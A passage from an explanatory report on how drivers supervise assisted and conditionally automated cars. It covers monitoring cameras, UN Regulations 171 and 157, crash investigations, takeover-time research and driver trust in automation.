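One way to count them is to give the driver an attention budget that runs down while she looks away and refills while she looks ahead. If a two-second budget ran down and refilled at the same rate, the San Antonio driver would have used it up 2.2 seconds before impact, assuming it was full when the five-second record began. That was probably too late to stop from 120 km/h, though an alert might have come earlier if he had already been glancing at the screen before the record began. Such a small budget would also run out for a driver carefully checking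 over her shoulder before changing lanes, unless the software recognised what she was doing.

The stationary Honda was also the kind of hazard for which the car most depended on its driver. Above 65 mph (about 105 km/h), Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. The engineers chose this because the sensors can mistake a distant sign or bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for nothing endangers the traffic behind. This left the driver to respond to stopped vehicles, but a fifth of a second of attention could satisfy the system that monitored the driver. The car's emergency braking was switched on but did not activate.

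The other crash, in Philadelphia, killed two people. Alcohol had impaired the Ford's driver, and the NTSB thinks she was probably using her phone. The camera could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at an object held in the same line of sight, so she could have used the phone there without setting off an alert.

Darkness, sunglasses and hats can also defeat a camera. According to Digital Trends, Tesla's owner's manual says that the vision-based monitoring does not activate if the driver's eyes are hidden, the lighting is poor or something covers the lens. Some owners have even put a doll's head or a photograph in front of the camera. Designers can make the car refuse to assist when the camera's view is blocked. UNECE takes this approach at least when the driver switches the system on, allowing the car to start assisting only if it can monitor her. The drawback is that the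 feature won't work for some attentive drivers who wear dark glasses on a sunny day.

Drowsiness has to be measured differently, because a driver who is nodding off may still be facing the road. Cameras can record how long and how often the driver's eyelids close. Older systems infer drowsiness from irregular steering, which works only when a person is steering. Ford's drowsiness feature uses this older method, so it doesn't work while BlueCruise is steering, and the Mach-E's camera is used only to detect distraction. In the San Antonio crash, the camera photographed the driver two seconds before impact, and his left eye appeared closed and his right eye partly open. A single image cannot distinguish a blink from sleep, and NTSB attributed the crash to distraction.

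GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026) reports that UN members adopted a separate regulation in 2026 for systems that detect fatigue and warn the driver. Because few drivers are dangerously sleepy, most warnings can be false even when the detector is fairly accurate. If, for example, drivers are dangerously sleepy on 5 of every 1,000 trips, a detector that catches 90% of those cases but also goes off on 2% of the other trips will give about 4.5 correct warnings and 20 false ones. More than four out of five drivers who receive the warning will know that it is wrong, and some will ignore the next one. A stricter threshold would reduce the false warnings, but the detector would then miss more of the sleepy drivers.

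UNECE acknowledges that the driver monitoring it requires cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement", in which a driver looks at the road but is thinking about something else.

### Warnings, the controlled stop and the lock-out

When the monitoring system detects a lapse, it has to get the driver's attention back without startling her or training her to ignore its warnings. Ford's sequence begins with a message on the instrument panel, accompanied by a chime unless she is already looking at the panel. If she does not look up, the sound becomes continuous, the car adds a warning she can feel, and finally it brakes.

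UNECE sets the latest time for each step at speeds above 10 km/h. Manufacturers may act sooner or skip steps. Counting from the moment the driver lets go of the wheel or looks away, the limits in the original version of the regulation, which entered into force in September 2024, work out like this:

| Lapse | First request | Stronger request, with sound or vibration | Alert to take direct control | Car begins to stop |
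|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel | 5 s, or 10 s if her eyes are on the road | 15 to 20 s | No separate limit | 25 to 30 s |
| Eyes off the road | 5 s | 8 s | 13 s | 18 s |

At 120 km/h a car covers about 170 metres in five seconds and 600 metres in 18. The sequence can therefore offer protection when a driver has fainted or fallen asleep on an open road, but not when a lorry is standing 200 metres ahead. In the Jiangxi crash, the driver's hands were off the wheel for about 13 seconds, for which the limits for hands alone would have required a visual request but no sound.

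Under the original UNECE regulation, the driver counts as attentive again after looking at a relevant area for a "sufficient" time, which must be at least 200 milliseconds, the same figure as in Ford's system. But manufacturers must also have a strategy for repeated short glances away, such as requiring a longer look at the road before the timer resets. They choose the strategy, so how well the rule would have dealt with the San Antonio glances depends on what the approval authority accepts.

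If the driver still does not respond, the car has to bring itself to a safe stop. Stopping in its own lane may create the same hazard that both Fords failed to avoid. UNECE therefore requires that systems able to suggest or make lane changes can also move the car towards a slower or emergency lane on a motorway when possible and safe. False alarms are most dangerous at this stage, because needless braking on a motorway may cause a crash, while a needless chime only annoys the driver. The car therefore has to give the driver several chances to show that she is awake.

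The last measure is a lock-out. Under the regulation, if the car has begun such a stop more than once on the same trip, it must block assistance until the next time the driver starts the car. This gives her a reason to respond to warnings, and unlike a chime, she cannot get used to it. But it also takes assistance away from people whom the sensors have misjudged. And a driver who is locked out because she keeps dozing off can go on driving by hand, which may be even more dangerous, so the car should probably also recommend a break.

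Besides monitoring, giving a driver some of the work can keep her involved. Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, and warned against staging extra failures to keep them alert, because they would stop trusting the system. A car can leave some decisions to the driver, for example by asking her to confirm a lane change before making it. She then has a reason to check her mirrors, though confirming could become as automatic as filling in a log.

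The rules are moving away from such involvement. A UN committee adopted a further series of amendments to Regulation 171 in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). An expert group had endorsed the changes that January. They let cars overtake without the driver's confirmation, and drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC). ETSC objected that looking ahead does not prove that a driver is ready to act. Norway welcomed the draft's stricter monitoring but worried that the extended hands-off use could bring assistance too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026).

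Some details were still under discussion in May. A proposal from that month, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let cars omit the hands-on request at up to 130 km/h on roads built like motorways, if they issued it at least seven seconds before such a road ended. It would also limit glances at the dashboard to three seconds. Removing the hands-on request spares attentive drivers a nuisance, but it leaves the camera as the main check on whether drivers are supervising.

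### From Tempe to Fairfield

In the first widely known failure of supervision, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The car was running an automated driving system still under development, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The employee's task was therefore much like that of a Level 2 driver.

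The NTSB reported in 2019 that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking at her phone during the trip and looked up only about a second before the collision. Uber had earlier cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and managers rarely checked the video recordings of operators. The NTSB blamed the crash on the operator's distraction but also criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency. The operator became distracted even though she was trained and paid to supervise the car, so promising to read the manual is unlikely to keep a car owner attentive.

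Tesla's case raised the question of how a manufacturer should keep millions of private drivers attentive. In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into 11 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had struck vehicles at emergency scenes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot's controls did not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily.

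Digital Trends describes the remedy as a software update that made visual alerts more prominent, made the steering assistance easier to switch on and off, added checks, and let the car suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024 NHTSA began examining whether the update was enough, citing crashes in cars that already had it and its own tests of updated cars. A software recall can reach nearly every car within weeks, but that doesn't show whether the new alerts keep drivers attentive.

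NHTSA later opened separate investigations into the more capable Full Self-Driving. In the largest, it is examining whether the car detects glare, dust and similar conditions that blind its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time. Such a warning matters for supervision because it gives the driver a reason to watch more closely.

*House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes the group more loosely as drivers who were asleep or otherwise distracted, and adds that California drivers had received 13 citations. One owner told NBC that he sleeps while the system drives: "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away."

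The videos show that the monitoring can fail, but not how often. Nobody knows how many sleeping drivers went unfilmed, how many the car woke up, or whether every car in the videos had assistance switched on.

In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US transportation secretary about the videos. He asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked or the driver in sunglasses or a hat, and requested answers by 30 September. He also objected to a message that encourages the driver to "stay focused with FSD" when the car detects drowsiness. Drowsiness is a harder problem than a blocked camera, because a tired driver who is going to carry on regardless may be safer if the car keeps her in her lane, but having less to do may also send her to sleep. Advising her to stop would be better, because offering assistance makes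 it easier to continue.

Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove past cones, flares and emergency lights into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California. It hit a parked highway patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. The 22-year-old driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. His statement is the main evidence for that. Digital Trends reports that investigators have not independently confirmed that the system was active at impact, and that the highway patrol has not released the car's model or software version.

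The car's data logs could show whether the system was on, as he says. If it was, the car failed to respond to the closure and its monitoring failed to deal with a sleeping driver. If not, the crash was like the many that sleepy drivers have caused in ordinary cars.

The following month, police in Ottawa stopped a Tesla driver who had both eyes closed and no hands on the wheel, and fined the driver 490 Canadian dollars (Fadilpasic, 2026, *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*).

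### Whether assistance lowers the risk anyway

Supporters of driver assistance can accept all this and still argue that it makes driving safer. People fell asleep and read messages at the wheel long before cars could steer themselves. A car that stays in its lane and keeps its distance may prevent more crashes than complacency causes, though the prevented crashes are never recorded on video. In the invented example above, the driver with the better car is safer as long as she misses fewer than 10% of its errors.

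The argument is plausible, but crash reports can't confirm or refute it. Since July 2021, American manufacturers have had to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85% of the total, while nine manufacturers had reported fewer than 10 each. Much of that gap may come from how companies find out about crashes. Most of Tesla's reports came from data its cars transmit, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum. The NTSB concludes that the database probably misses many crashes.

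Even a complete count of crashes would have to be divided by the distance people drive with the system on, and the resulting rate would need a fair comparison. Drivers use assistance mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per kilometre than city streets, so comparing assisted driving with all manual driving would make the system look safer than it is. The manual kilometres should come from similar drivers and cars on the same kinds of road, at similar times and in similar weather. The cars should have the same emergency braking, or its benefits will be attributed to automated steering. Crashes shortly after the system switches off should count against it, since it may have created the situation that the driver then failed to recover from.

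A manufacturer could get a more convincing answer by offering a new feature to a randomly chosen half of its eligible cars first and comparing all crashes in both halves, whether or not the feature was on. That would also capture effects outside assisted driving, such as people setting off tired because they expect the car to help. The trial would need a large fleet because serious crashes are rare, and it would have to run long enough for complacency to develop, since results from the first month might make the feature look safer than it is.

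Regulators have been extending the rules without such evidence. When the UN expert group discussed the latest changes to Regulation 171 in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anything showed that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the task force replied that each new series added uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies, and the chair of the expert group said the group would welcome data. In the United States, the NTSB recommended in 2017 that manufacturers report the miles driven with such systems on, along with the crashes. It closed that recommendation as unmet in 2026 and replaced it with others on crash notification and data recording. These would improve the count of crashes but not supply the mileage.

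## Giving control back to the driver in time

Level 2 drivers should already be watching the road when something goes wrong, though people are bad at keeping this up. Level 3 drivers are allowed to look away, so the car has to warn them early enough for them to stop what they are doing, work out what is happening and start driving.

### One takeover from start to finish

The commuter is reading her mail at 100 km/h when her car approaches the motorway roadworks, which its Level 3 feature cannot handle. The car must first detect from a map, a sign or the cones that it is reaching its limit, and the later it does so, the less time she has to take over. It then issues the takeover request, typically a sound with a message on a display.

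She looks up, puts down her phone, and moves her hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people took longer to move their arms from the other task to the controls than to notice and process the request.

The driver can look at the road while she is still reaching for the wheel, but understanding the situation takes longer. She has to find out which lane is closing, whether there is a gap beside her and how fast the lorry behind is coming before she can decide whether to brake or change lanes. Afterwards, she still has to steady the car in its new lane and at its new speed.

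Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first driving action, so it leaves out the last of these stages. Many researchers count an action only once the wheel has turned by 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by 10%, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026). These thresholds are meant to exclude a driver who has only touched the wheel. Other researchers count touching the wheel or pressing a button, so they report shorter times for the same behaviour.

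Takeover quality is how well the driver drives once she has control. Researchers measure it by how close she came to a collision, how hard she braked and how sharply she steered, and sometimes by asking her how the takeover felt. A fast takeover isn't always a good one, and Zhang and colleagues mention several experiments in which people with little time responded quickly but braked or steered violently. The measures can also conflict, since a driver may stay well clear of an obstacle by braking so abruptly that she alarms herself and the driver behind. The review lists 38 indicators, and researchers have not agreed on a standard set.

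The time budget limits both speed and quality. Experimenters often use 7 seconds, which at 100 km/h is 194 metres. If a stationary obstacle blocks the road at the end of that distance and she can only brake, the effect of her takeover time works out like this:

| First action after | Distance already covered | Distance left | Steady braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 56 m | 139 m | 2.8 m/s² |
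| 3 s | 83 m | 111 m | 3.5 m/s² |
| 4 s | 111 m | 83 m | 4.6 m/s² |
| 5 s | 139 m | 56 m | 6.9 m/s² |
| 6 s | 167 m | 28 m | 13.9 m/s² |

A good car on a dry road can brake at perhaps 8 to 10 m/s². A driver who acts after six seconds is within her time budget but will still hit the obstacle unless she can steer around it.

### What 129 studies found

Zhang and colleagues collected 129 experimental studies from 2000 to 2018 in which people with their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals took back control after a request or a critical event. The studies had 4,556 participants and produced 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. Only five used a real car.

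The researchers analysed these averages in three ways. They first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as driving with and without a phone in the hand. Little else differs between the two conditions, so a difference in takeover time can be read as cause and effect. But each experiment varies only a few things, so the researchers also correlated 18 features of the studies with the takeover times across all 520 conditions. These correlations cover more factors but are easier to misread, because the features can be related to each other. For instance, studies with better simulators also tended to have older participants.

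The third method, a mixed-effects model, estimates the effects of several features together while allowing for the fact that some studies produce longer times than others for unknown reasons. In outline:

ln(T) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + u + e

T is the average takeover time in a condition, each x is a feature that is present or absent, each b is the size of that feature's effect, u is the effect of the particular study, and e is the remaining variation. Because the model predicts the logarithm of the time, each feature multiplies the time instead of adding a fixed number of seconds. The coefficient for a handheld device is 0.231, and e^0.231 is 1.26, so holding one makes a takeover 26% longer.

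The overall average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of that variation comes from differences in the task. The longest time is from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where participants had no reason to hurry. In another experiment, participants only had to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign, and they took 0.87 seconds on average.

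The next table compares the first and third methods. The model's baseline case is an urgent takeover in a Level 3 car, with an audible request, no other traffic to consider, and a driver looking at something she is not holding. Her estimated takeover time is 2.15 seconds.

| Condition | Difference within studies | Difference in the model |
|---|---|---|
| More time available, or low instead of high urgency | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
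| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Having to consider other traffic | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Audible request instead of none or a visual one only | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Not included |

The figures of 0.49 and 1.41 seconds in the middle column come from five studies or fewer. Vibration and sound both helped by about the same amount compared with a purely visual request, which someone looking at a screen can easily miss.

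Drivers take longer to take over when the car gives them more notice. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing what drivers are able to do from what they are motivated to do. Given time, a driver checks her mirrors and adjusts her seat before she takes the wheel. A long average takeover time may therefore mean that the car gave people plenty of notice, and the researchers advise designers not to aim for a short one for its own sake.

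According to the abstract, all three methods showed that practice makes people faster. But prior experience is not among the 18 features, so the evidence comes only from the comparisons within studies. Practice still matters when interpreting the other results, because in 92 of the 129 studies the same people went through several conditions, so many of the averages include people who had taken over minutes earlier. An owner whose car has not issued a takeover request for months may be more like a first-time participant, who was about a second slower.

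The analysis found no consistent effect of age. Older drivers may compensate for slower reactions by taking over promptly even when there is no hurry, or by getting less absorbed in the non-driving task.

It is hard to tell how far these times apply to real roads. People may hurry less in a simulator because they are in no danger. Liang and colleagues calculate in their review that 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers took 1.14 seconds on average, less than half as long as in the experiments. But the manufacturers' drivers were presumably watching the road, which the owner of a Level 3 car does not have to do. The experimental averages are also biased downward because they leave out participants who never reacted.

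### The slow drivers

Drivers who react very late are the most likely to crash, and an average reaction time gives little information about them. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of reaction times rose together across 397 conditions, with a correlation of 0.82. Whatever slows drivers on average therefore also tends to make their reaction times vary more.

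An example with invented inputs shows what this does to a 7-second budget. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, in which most people are fairly quick and a few take much longer. With a mean m and a standard deviation s, the share of drivers who need longer than t seconds is:

1 − Φ((ln t − μ) / σ), where σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and μ = ln m − σ²/2

Φ(z) is the share of a normal bell curve that lies below z. If the mean is 3 seconds and the standard deviation is 1.5, then σ is 0.47, μ is 0.99, and about 2% of drivers need longer than 7 seconds. If the mean is 5 seconds and the standard deviation is 2.5, about 17% of drivers need longer than 7 seconds, roughly eight times as many.

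The spread in drivers' times matters even when the mean stays the same. Halving the first group's standard deviation to 0.75 would leave only about one driver in 5,500 late. A designer who knows only that drivers take 3 seconds on average cannot tell whether the time budget is too short for one driver in 50 or one in several thousand.

Drivers also need to act well before the seven seconds run out. In the braking example, a driver who waits more than five seconds has to brake very hard or steer. About 9% of the first group and 41% of the second took longer than five seconds.

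The worst cases may not belong to such a distribution of takeover times. A driver who has fallen asleep differs from an alert one in more than speed, and no practical time budget will be long enough for her. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot establish from their analysis what time budget is safe.

### How much time to give

Liang and colleagues' review lists 11 studies whose recommended time budgets for taking over range from 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of them, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one, so those recommendations depend partly on which budgets were tested. For example, an experiment that finds drivers do better with 7 seconds than with 4 doesn't establish that 7 is enough.

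A very long budget may have drawbacks too. If the request comes long before the driver can see a reason for it, she may take it for a false alarm or go back to her film. The review proposes that outcomes improve as the budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly decline. This curve comes from a reading of the literature and has not been fitted to data, so nobody yet knows where the decline begins. In one experiment with budgets of up to 60 seconds, 10 seconds was judged acceptable, while older people in another preferred 45 seconds over 15.

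The reviewers conclude that a car should not give everyone the same budget. It should predict how long this driver will need in this situation and add a takeover buffer, which is the time left for the manoeuvre after her first action:

Time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports a simulator experiment with 57 people in Delft to find out how large the buffer should be. The simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway while participants did a memory task of varying difficulty. Seven seconds before it would reach a crash scene, the car beeped three times and asked them to take over. They then had to change lanes. Each person did this nine times, with no, some or dense traffic.

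Nobody crashed, but denser traffic made people brake harder, steer more sharply and feel less safe. A harder memory task had weaker effects. The best results came with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds, and the researchers suggest that longer buffers would add little.

The experiment supports that conclusion only weakly, because the researchers did not vary the buffer. Every budget was 7 seconds, so a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds means that the person took over within 1 to 2 seconds. These people may have done well because they were skilled or because the traffic was light, and they might also have done well with less time. The experiment also could not test buffers longer than 7 seconds.

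Participants also said how much more or less time they would have liked, and most wanted more than 7 seconds. The researchers turned these answers into a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if it is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds otherwise. The rule matched people's stated preferences with an average error 13% smaller than that of a fixed 7 seconds. But the researchers apparently tested it on the same answers they had derived it from, and no participant drove with it.

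The rule also gives some slower drivers less time than faster ones. A driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, but one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.4. A designer would want to smooth out that drop before putting the rule in a car.

An adaptive budget also requires the car to identify the problem early enough. At 100 km/h, a car travels 260 metres in 9.35 seconds. Identifying a motorway exit from that distance is easy because it is on the map, but spotting a mattress in the lane is hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend sensors with a longer range and cars that warn one another by radio.

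### The first seconds at the wheel

If the time budget is too short, the car might still help after the driver has taken over, but it would have to recognise from her first movements that the takeover was going wrong. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a model for this and tested it on recorded takeovers.

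Forty-one participants, aged 20 to 35, sat in the cockpit of a real car surrounded by a projected motorway. They watched the road, watched a video, played a game on a phone or read a book while the car drove at 100 km/h towards roadworks in its lane. The request to take over came 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds before the car would reach the roadworks. Participants had to brake to take control, then move right into slower traffic. Each did 32 takeovers, for a total of 1,312.

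The researchers report that 200 collisions made up about 57.3% of all those recorded, so roughly 350 takeovers, or 27%, ended in a crash. None did in the Delft simulator. Time budgets as short as 4 seconds, books and phones in people's hands, and a harder lane change could all have contributed to the higher crash rate. The two results show how much a crash rate in a simulator depends on the scenario.

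The model is a simulated driver with three human limitations. It misjudges the distance to other vehicles, and the error grows with distance. It overreacts to things that are rapidly getting closer, to a degree the researchers can adjust. Its actions take effect after a delay of up to two seconds. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for making progress and avoiding crashes so that it learned by trial and error which actions to take.

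During a real takeover, the software starts with 20 versions of this simulated driver, each with different settings. It compares how each would have driven over the past half-second with what the person did, and gives more weight to the versions that match. It then uses the weighted settings to simulate the next three seconds, and issues a warning if the simulation ends in a collision. It updates the settings as the person's driving changes.

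The model warned of 89.5% of the 200 sampled collisions at least half a second ahead, 80.5% at least one second ahead and 58.5% at least two seconds ahead. The corresponding figures were 41.5%, 12% and 0% for a simulated driver without the human limitations, and 22%, 19.5% and 15% for simply assuming that every vehicle would keep its speed and direction.

A car that began braking at 8 m/s² half a second before impact would lose about 14 km/h, which might make the crash less severe but would rarely prevent it. With two seconds, it would lose nearly 60 km/h. These percentages cover only takeovers that ended in a collision, so they do not show how often the model would raise a false alarm during a successful one. False alarms matter because braking against a driver who is in control creates a new danger.

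Sun and colleagues compared the model's settings with drivers' eye movements to check whether the settings reflect drivers' mental states. When the model indicated that a driver was unusually unsure of distances, the driver's gaze was usually abnormal too, either scattered or fixed on one spot. But the model showed nothing unusual during about half of the periods of abnormal gaze, so it seems to capture only some of what happens when people take over.

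### What the UN rules require

In most of these experiments, the driver must handle the hazard alone once her time to take over has run out. International rules do not allow a Level 3 car to leave her to do that. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers automated lane keeping on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. It took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which amendments raised to 130 km/h from January 2023. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties.

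The regulation calls the takeover request a transition demand and distinguishes between planned and unplanned events that trigger it. A planned event is one the car knows about beforehand, such as the motorway exit on its route. An unplanned event is likely to happen at some point, but the car does not know when. The regulation's examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. The commuter's roadworks could be either, depending on whether they were on the car's map when she switched the system on.

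When the car demands that the driver take over, the UN rule requires it to switch off whatever she is doing on its built-in displays. This stops a film on the centre screen but doesn't affect the phone in her hand, although handheld devices delay people much more. Zhang and colleagues would forbid handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover could occur and move them to a mounted display, which, combined with the UN rule, would let the car end them itself.

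If the driver does not respond, the car must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. It must ordinarily wait at least 10 seconds from the start of the demand before doing so, which is also how long Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers, according to Liang and colleagues. In the invented example, about 0.3% of the first group and 4% of the second would need longer than that. If the car works as the rules intend, it would slow to a stop for these drivers instead of hitting something. The stop has its own risks, but avoiding a crash no longer depends on the driver taking over in time.

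Some hazards leave no time to ask the driver to take over. The regulation defines an imminent collision risk as one that the car could not avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s², and requires the car to respond with an emergency manoeuvre. At 100 km/h, braking at that rate takes 77 metres, which the car would cover in 2.8 seconds without braking. That is almost exactly the average takeover time in the 129 studies, so if the hazard were any closer, the driver would take over too late in about half of cases or more.

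A severe failure is the hardest case. If the car loses its power supply or its brakes fail, it may start the minimal risk manoeuvre at once, but it has to do so with damaged equipment. The driver can override the system at any time, and after such a failure may have to do so with almost no notice.

### When the warning comes late or never

All of this assumes that the car detects when it has reached its limit. NHTSA has been investigating whether Teslas using Full Self-Driving do. It opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, an in-depth examination of a suspected defect, after which it can seek a recall.

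In crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the cars failed to detect poor visibility or alerted the driver only just before impact. The agency has not concluded that there is a defect.

A supervising driver may have seen the glare herself, but she cannot easily tell how much it affects the cameras. Low sun that only makes her squint might completely hide a pedestrian from the car, and dust that looks harmless to her might halve the car's detection range. If the car keeps steering smoothly, she has no sign that she should stop relying on it.

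Even an accurate alert can come too late. Suppose dust reduces the distance at which the cameras can recognise a stopped car to 60 metres. At 100 km/h, the car covers that distance in 2.2 seconds, which is less than the average takeover time. To give the driver 7 seconds, the car could travel no faster than 31 km/h. It therefore has to slow down as its view gets worse, before it has detected any hazard.

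UN Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 car to check continuously how far its sensors can detect, and its permitted speed depends on the result and on the surroundings. No such rule applies to Tesla's system, although a driver made complacent by months of good performance may need a warning just as much as a driver in a Level 3 car.

### Why Mercedes-Benz withdrew Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz came closest to putting these rules into practice with Drive Pilot, which it began offering in Germany in 2022 on the S-Class and the electric EQS, and later in California and Nevada. Drive Pilot did not sell well enough to continue, and Mercedes left it out of the revised S-Class in early 2026.

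At first the system worked only up to 60 km/h, which on a motorway means in a traffic jam. The later version worked up to 95 km/h, but at that speed it had to stay in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. The UN rules already allowed 130 km/h, and the 10-second warning time was probably part of the reason the system's limit was lower. In 10 seconds a car covers 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h, and a sensor that has to recognise hazards further ahead costs more and fails more often in rain or darkness.

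The frequent switch-offs that S&P Global noted were also a nuisance. Each one required another takeover, so an owner who had just started on her mail might have to put it away again.

A rough calculation suggests the price was hard to justify. Suppose an owner pays €6,500, the middle of S&P Global's price range, and can use the system for 10 minutes on each of 200 working days a year. Over four years, that comes to 133 hours at about €49 an hour. Etzioni and colleagues' respondents valued an hour of travel time saved at only about €33, and being able to read for an hour in a traffic jam is surely worth less than saving that hour.

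Mercedes-Benz now promotes MB.Drive Assist Pro, the supervised system that drove Engadget's tester through San Francisco. Because the driver has to supervise it, the company avoids the question of who is responsible for a crash that happens while the driver is reading.

BMW has also pulled back from Level 3, after offering a system for up to 60 km/h in its 7 Series. Honda was the first to put a Level 3 system on the road, in Japan in 2021, but leased out only 100 cars. Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot and Jeep, developed a system for up to 60 km/h but shelved it in 2025 before launch.

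General Motors plans to let drivers take their eyes off the road in an electric Cadillac from 2028. In December 2025 China approved two Level 3 models for trials on designated roads, one at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and the other at up to 80 km/h in Beijing.

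## Matching the driver's trust to what the car can do

Engineers and regulators determine what a system may do and how much warning it gives, but the driver decides whether to switch it on and how closely to watch it. Both decisions depend partly on how much she trusts the car. A driver who trusts it too much may miss a hazard it cannot handle, while one who trusts it too little gets no benefit from a system she has paid for.

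### Trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. A commuter reading her mail while her car drives on the motorway is vulnerable because she cannot check everything the car is doing.

Reliance is a behaviour, such as switching the system on, leaving it on or looking away from the road. Lee and See describe a sequence in which a person's beliefs about a machine shape their attitude to it, which shapes their intentions and then their behaviour. Other factors can intervene. A commuter may trust her car and still drive by hand because the next exit is too close to make switching the system on worthwhile. She may also use a system she distrusts because she has an urgent message to answer.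 Low use therefore doesn't prove distrust, and increasing her trust in the car may not change what she does.

### Three tests of appropriate trust

Lee and See's first test is calibration, the match between how much a person trusts a system and what it can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. When a navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost part of the benefit of installing them. In a car, disuse may lead to a crash that the system would have prevented.

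The second test is resolution, which is how much a person's trust changes when the car's ability changes. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error once every 5,000 km on a dry motorway and once every 50 km in heavy rain. A driver who trusts it almost as much in the rain has poor resolution.

The third is specificity. Trust with high functional specificity differs from one function of the car to another. Engadget's tester had good reason to trust his Mercedes-Benz among double-parked cars, but less reason to trust its automatic lane changes. Trust with high temporal specificity changes as the car's ability changes from moment to moment. For example, it drops when low sun blinds the cameras.

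Trust that is well calibrated on average can still fail the other two tests. A driver whose general level of trust matches the car's average performance may trust it too much in rain and too little on a dry road. If a survey asked her how much she trusts her car, her answer would look reasonable.

### Why measures of trust disagree

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask drivers about it. In *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019), people in a driving simulator rated five or seven statements about the system on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers paused the drive after every overtaking manoeuvre to track changes in trust. However, answering questions about trust may change how drivers then watch the car, and they couldn't be interrupted like this on a real road.

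Questions about a person's general character are less useful. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected more of an automated system's failures than the others did (53.4% versus 18.7%). Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, though they think this needs more research.

Gaze can be recorded without interrupting the driver, and the usual assumption is that people who trust the car look at the road less. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 people who sat in a real Peugeot 308 in front of a panoramic screen and alternated between manual and automated driving. They had no other task. Compared with manual driving, the share of time they spent looking at the speedometer fell by about two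 thirds during automated driving, and the share spent looking at a tablet mounted in the car rose by about 60%. The share spent looking through the windscreen did not differ significantly.

The longer looks at the tablet don't necessarily indicate excessive trust. People may have been checking on the car, because the tablet displayed the speed limit, upcoming roadworks and a rating of how well the car could perceive its surroundings. Cai and colleagues expected more trusting people to monitor less, but they asked about trust only once, after the drive, so they could not tell how much someone trusted the car at the moment she looked away.

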